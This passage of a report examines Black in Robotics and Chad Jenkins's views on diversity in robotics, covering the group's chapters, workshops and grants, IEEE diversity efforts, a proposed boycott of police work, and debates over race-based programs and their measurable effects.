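Jenkins and Black in Robotics differ over how to make institutions change. The organization's three pillars depend on willing participants, whereas Jenkins wanted universities to lose money. They differ partly because they addressed different audiences. University departments depend on federal grants, which gives the government leverage over them that no non-profit has over a robot manufacturer. Jenkins also says less in his own name about friendship and support among Black roboticists, which Black in Robotics treats as a purpose in itself.

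In practice the gap is narrower, because the shared courses depend on goodwill and sponsorship, as Black in Robotics does. Amazon has helped fund both the courses and the organisation's Boston chapter. Jenkins warned that the courses could not continue and grow without such supporters. Without compulsory funding conditions to give other universities a reason to copy the courses, he had to find volunteers.

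### His views in 2026

In *Understanding Robotics Research and Education* (Jenkins and Cunningham, 2026), an interview for the Social Science Research Council's Just Tech program, Jenkins returns to the mistakes of AI systems, this time without discussing race. He thinks the biggest problem is that people can't tell when an AI system is right, because it presents wrong answers with the same confidence as right ones. A mistake in a letter does little damage, but a robot with enough force can hurt someone.

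Jenkins describes himself as "an amateur ethicist at best" and would rather work with ethicists than try to be one. He fears that robotics will repeat the history of computing, whose developers built first and thought about privacy and security afterwards. At Michigan, students now take a class on human-robot systems in their third semester, before most of the advanced technical work. They learn to consult the people who will use a robot or be affected by it, and to consider whether changing a procedure would solve the problem better than a machine. The class helps bring in the community voices that Alka Roy had found missing from technology projects.

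In 2020 Jenkins wanted conditions on new research funding. In the interview he emphasizes the need for funding itself, pleading with Americans to invest in science and in "a diverse and excellent body of scholars". He doesn't mention Title VI or ineligibility, but the interviewer, Jay Cunningham, didn't ask about either, so Jenkins may well hold the same view as before. He sounds more hopeful about the field, which he says is becoming more diverse.

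Jenkins joined the board of Black in AI in May 2026. "For AI to work well for anyone, AI has to work well for everyone," he said in Black in AI's announcement (2026). The sentence adapts one from the 2020 letter, whose signers wrote that they could not ask for equal opportunity for anyone without demanding it for everyone. Equal opportunity is a legal claim, and a university that denies it can lose its grants, whereas almost any company would accept the aim of making AI work well.

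## What the organisation did and how the field responded

Jenkins wanted the government to make inclusion a condition of research funding. Black in Robotics could only ask for help, and it received enough to run a small set of programs, several of which were still running in 2026. According to its published lists, 31 students and postdoctoral researchers have received its grants since December 2022. It also has four chapters and scheduled about 30 workshops between 2021 and 2024.

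### Chapters and workshops

Boston was the pilot chapter. Howard told The Robot Report that starting there would let the group "figure it all out" before expanding to other places with both a robotics industry and universities to supply it. Amazon Robotics paid for events and lent space in Amazon's offices in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The organisers planned a first event for January 2021, but the chapter launched online on 30 March.

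Amazon Science's November 2020 announcement of the chapter names eight members of the leadership team: Howard, Kennedy, Berry, Holliday, Edward Tunstel, Quincy Kissiedu-Brown, Yves Nazon and Kwesi Rutledge. Jenkins is not among them. The wording leaves room for other members, but the list dates from the organisation's first months, so it is better evidence of who ran the organisation at the start than the current list of directors. Jenkins did know several people on the team. Nazon and Rutledge were graduate students at Michigan, and Kissiedu-Brown, as Quincy Brown, had initiated the Black in Computing letter with him.

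The San Francisco Bay Area chapter followed on 28 August 2022. In February 2024 it ran a three-hour session on résumés, LinkedIn profiles and job interviews. Chapters in Atlanta and the United Kingdom came later. Academics at King's College London and University College London lead the UK chapter, and Black in Robotics' *BiR UK Chapter* lists planned networking events, workshops and career fairs. It gives no launch date and describes no past events, so the chapter may have barely started. The Robot Report had expected chapters in Colorado, Michigan and Pittsburgh, but none of them has one.

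Most of the workshops were online classes for beginners. Black in Robotics lists 14 between February and August 2021, mainly on Arduino, a cheap programmable circuit board, and ROS 2, widely used open-source robot software. According to ASME, Hendrix Morehead, who was eight, took three of Berry's classes that summer, two of them meant for college students. By 2024 the organisation charged $5 for a session on programming an AI assistant and $35 for one where participants built and kept a small robot. Sponsors paid the rest of the cost of the kit and its postage within the United States. One of these sessions was limited to 25 people, but the notices don't include attendance figures. The organisation ran virtual workshops again in the summer of 2025.

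Black in Robotics partnered with the Pan-African Robotics Competition in 2021 to reach young Black roboticists in Africa and the diaspora. The competition takes students from the age of 11, and Black in Robotics concentrated on its Engineers League, whose teams have two to eight members. Each mentor was to stay with one team through both phases. Wessling reports that by 2024 the competition had included over 30 countries and offered $20,000 in scholarships, but these are the competition's achievements, not those of Black in Robotics. It is unclear how many Black in Robotics members acted as mentors.

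### Money for students

The grants are easier to count because Black in Robotics names past recipients in *Student and Postdoc Conference Travel Reimbursements*, *BiR + 3M Master Student Tution Fellowship*, and its notices for a doctoral award with Google and a "legacy" scholarship. Amazon runs and pays for the Day One Fellowship, a separate program, but Black in Robotics helped with mentoring and networking when the fellowship began.

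| Program | Who can apply | Amount | Recipients listed | Latest activity found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference travel | Students and postdocs at US institutions with an accepted publication | Up to $2,000 | 15 people, 16 awards | Open to applications in May 2026 |
| 3M fellowship | Master's students in robotics or a related field | $15,000 to $25,000 | 12 | Fellows named for 2026–27 |
| Google award | Doctoral students in the US | $25,000 | 4 | Autumn 2023 |
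| Legacy scholarship | Students at eligible US and Canadian universities | Up to C$50,000 (about US$36,000) | 2 | Spring 2024 |
| Amazon Day One | Master's students at partner universities | Tuition, living expenses and other costs | 27 | 2024 |

The 3M fellowship has been the organisation's most durable programme, with four groups of fellows since 2023. The latest application deadline was 31 July 2026. Selectors look at academic record, financial need, career goals and references, and they give credit for "distance traveled", meaning the social and economic barriers an applicant has overcome. They consider the technical skills 3M wants in an intern only when choosing between otherwise equal candidates. 3M can therefore find recruits through the fellowship but can't choose only the students who suit it.

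The travel awards are small, but they meet a need because robotics researchers publish much of their work at conferences. Jasmine Berry, a postdoctoral fellow in Jenkins's laboratory at Michigan, received one in August 2023 to present a method for dividing tasks among robots. De'Aira Bryant, now a director of Black in Robotics, received one that October.

The awards reimburse students only after they have paid, so a student without savings or a helpful supervisor might not be able to go. The organisation said in its launch notice, published in Silicon Valley Robotics' *Black in Robotics Student Grants and T-shirt Store*, that it was working on ways to pay students in advance, but the terms still provide only for reimbursement.

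The Amazon fellowship is much larger than any of these. It began in August 2021 with six fellows at Harvard, MIT and Stanford and a commitment of $1 million a year, according to Black in Robotics. The four Google awards totalled $100,000, and the 16 travel awards $32,000 at most. Amazon Science's *Amazon Robotics names 2024 Day One Fellowship Program recipients* reports that by 2024 Amazon had supported 27 fellows and was working with seven universities. The announcement doesn't mention Black in Robotics, so the partnership may have lapsed by then. It is unclear whether Amazon named any fellows in 2025 or 2026.

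### Conferences and the professional society

Soon after it was founded, Black in Robotics held its formal launch at IROS, one of the two largest robotics conferences, on 31 October 2020. It also held events there for allies the next day and for students two weeks later. The conference and the group produced three short videos with support from Toyota Research Institute. *#IROS2020 BiR-IROS* (Carrillo-Zapata, 2020) lists 13 speakers, including Berry, two engineers from a Nigerian robotics centre, and allies such as Keay. They talked about their research, how they got into robotics and why diversity matters to the field.

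At ICRA, the other large conference, the organisation holds a social hour. More than 50 people came in 2022, when Howard described the group's work over ice cream. The group met again at the 2025 conference in Atlanta, and IEEE ICRA's *Black in Robotics and Blacks in Technology Social* lists a joint event with another non-profit at the 2026 conference. Providing a room and a place on the program takes little from a conference, but the event may matter more to a student who has never met another Black roboticist. In 2022, however, only people registered for the conference could attend.

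The main professional body in the field is the Robotics and Automation Society (RAS), part of the engineers' association IEEE. On 15 June 2020, fifteen past presidents of IEEE condemned the killing of George Floyd in *An open letter to our fellow IEEE members*. That September, Vanderborght and Okamura (2020) wrote in the society's magazine, in *United Against Racism and a Call for Action*, that there are "very few black roboticists worldwide" and that a research group cannot claim success just because it includes many nationalities. They called designing a soap dispenser that doesn't work for dark skin an ethical mistake as well as a technical one. They also wanted the field to stop using "master" and "slave" for a controlling device and the one it controls, and an RAS committee was already working on replacements.

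Seth Hutchinson, then the society's president, devoted his September column to roboticists' personal responsibility for social justice. In December, he described institutional measures in *IEEE and RAS Diversity and Inclusion Initiatives* (Hutchinson, 2020), including compulsory implicit bias training for members of some award committees and recommendations that conferences offer childcare and appoint a diversity chair. An RAS subcommittee had spent a year collecting data on the society's progress.

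Much of this was not a response to Black in Robotics. IEEE had set up its diversity committee in 2019, and the RAS subcommittee must have started work well before the summer of 2020. The clearest new step came a few months later, when RAS launched its own Committee on Diversity and Inclusion. Hutchinson announced in IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine (2021) that its chairs were Allison Okamura and Chad Jenkins. Okamura was also on the Black in Robotics allies' committee. Jenkins's formal position in the field's diversity efforts was therefore in the professional society.

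Hutchinson acknowledged that the society's most significant progress was limited to gender and to certain regions. Women had won three of the six open seats on its governing committee, but he expressed only a hope for more racial diversity among members and leaders. The society's general commitment to diversity has lasted, at least in writing. In 2025, its diversity statement appeared on the website of ECMR, a European conference on mobile robots.

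### Companies and senior researchers

Tye Brady, the chief technology officer of Amazon Robotics, said openly that the Boston chapter would enrich the company's "talent pipeline". This commercial motive is useful to Black in Robotics because a company that needs engineers has a reason to keep funding the group after public attention moves on, though it may stop when it needs fewer engineers.

Howard was pleasantly surprised by the wider interest. She said about one company a month was asking what it could do, which would be roughly a dozen enquiries a year. Amazon, Google, 3M and Toyota Research Institute are the only companies named as paying for particular programs. There may be other sponsors, and some companies may have changed their hiring without giving money. Still, an enquiry takes almost no effort, so it is weak evidence of commitment.

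Well-known senior researchers joined Black in Robotics as allies. Howard told Amazon Science that she wanted allies from the beginning because connecting Black roboticists only with each other would not "move the needle". Silicon Valley Robotics lists 12 members of the allies' steering committee, including Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley, Vijay Kumar of the University of Pennsylvania and Henrik Christensen of the University of California, San Diego. People like these run large laboratories and can influence who gets jobs and invitations to speak. The list doesn't show how much work each member did.

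### Refusing to work with the police

Some roboticists thought the field should go further and refuse certain work. In the open letter *No Justice, No Robots* (2020), signers pledge not to facilitate or publish research done with state and local police, or with national agencies such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement. They also refuse money for technology intended for such agencies, and promise to petition their universities to cut ties with brutal or prejudiced police forces. They accept that some researchers do valuable work with police, and think legislation would probably protect against misuse better than their refusal.

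The letter was not aimed at Black in Robotics. Its first signatory is Tom Williams of the Colorado School of Mines, who had spoken alongside Jenkins on the June 2020 panel. Keay was the only member of the allies' committee to sign, and none of the four credited founders of Black in Robotics signed.

Williams and Haring (2023) developed the pledge into a fuller argument in a paper also titled *No Justice, No Robots*. They hold that researchers should collaborate only with partners they have good reason to trust. They argue that American policing as an institution has not earned that trust, so even a helpful project with a well-meaning officer is unjustified. A researcher who builds a bomb-disposal robot with one police department risks its misuse by another, and also lends the police respectability. The risk of misuse is real, since Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot to kill a gunman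 in 2016.

Their third risk directly concerns the aims of Black in Robotics. Williams and Haring argue that students from communities the police have oppressed, whom roboticists want to recruit, may be reluctant to join a laboratory or university that works with the police. If so, police projects could undo some of the good that mentoring does. The worry is plausible, but a survey of students would be needed to show how many feel this way.

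Howard's objection that others will say yes if ethical people refuse is hard to dismiss. Williams and Haring answer that robots are specialised machines, which police would struggle to acquire and use without roboticists' cooperation. But they also report that the Pentagon had transferred about 700 robots to police forces by 2016, and a boycott by university researchers would not have stopped those transfers. A boycott would probably have more effect on new systems designed for police.

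Mathematicians had a similar argument in public. When some called for a boycott of work with the police in 2020, the American Mathematical Society published the call alongside three letters opposing the boycott, according to the Just Mathematics Collective, a group that formed during that year's protests.

### Objections to programs defined by race

Another objection is that nobody should award money or opportunities by race. Critics say race is a poor guide to need, since a Black student may come from a rich family and a white student from a poor one. They also think it unfair to exclude individuals because their group is well represented. The argument has had some success in court. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that a grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women probably broke an 1866 civil rights law that forbids racial discrimination in contracts.

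The grants from Black in Robotics largely avoid this problem. Applicants for the 3M fellowship must be members, but membership is free and open to all, and the selection criteria include financial hardship but not race. An organisation with this name will attract mostly Black applicants, but advertising to a group that other programs have missed is different from excluding everyone else. Amazon's fellowship was more open to the objection because Amazon once described it as a program for Black, Latinx and Native American students. By 2024, Amazon referred more broadly to backgrounds "historically underrepresented in STEM".

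ASME, The Robot Report and Amazon Science profiled Black in Robotics without quoting any critics. This is weak evidence of general approval, because such profiles are usually friendly and people who disliked the group may have kept quiet or complained elsewhere.

### Has the field become more diverse?

Events, grants and sponsors show that the organisation was active, but not whether more Black people have entered robotics or stayed in it. Berry told Wessling in 2024 that the field had grown more diverse in recent years but that progress was slow. The article's figures, including the 4.2% of engineering bachelor's degrees earned by Black students, are for 2018, two years before the organisation existed, so they provide a baseline but can't test Berry's claim.

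A later figure for the Black share of engineering bachelor's degrees, whether higher or lower, could not show what Black in Robotics had achieved. American universities award roughly 135,000 of these degrees a year, so raising the share by one percentage point would take about 1,350 more Black graduates annually. Black in Robotics has given grants to 31 people in all, most of whom already had a bachelor's degree. Its workshops reach younger students, but they will take years to appear in the degree figures. Hendrix Morehead, for example, is unlikely to do so before the mid-2030s.

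Forces much larger than the organisation also affect the share of graduates who are Black. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities just as the organisation began. Many universities and companies started their own diversity programs in 2020, and some later cut them. The National Society of Black Engineers has recruited and supported students since 1975. The share can also fall while the number of Black graduates rises, if other groups grow faster.

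The official statistics would also leave out some of the organisation's successes. At least five of the twelve 3M fellows grew up or studied in Africa or the Caribbean. Federal figures count students on temporary visas separately, whatever their race, so a Nigerian fellow on a student visa would not raise the Black share. Engineering degrees are also a limited guide to robotics, because the field draws on computer science too and employs only a small fraction of engineers.

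Following the recipients would be more informative. Google's four awardees agreed to send brief annual updates so that the company and Black in Robotics could track the award's effect. Amazon has published encouraging stories about its fellows. Chris Croft became a data scientist at Amazon Robotics, and Raechel Walker went on to a doctorate at MIT, where she also won a travel award from Black in Robotics. But Amazon chose which stories to tell, and students strong enough to win these fellowships might have done well anyway. A fairer test would be to compare recipients, several years after the awards, with applicants who narrowly missed out. With so few awards, even this comparison could detect only a large effect.
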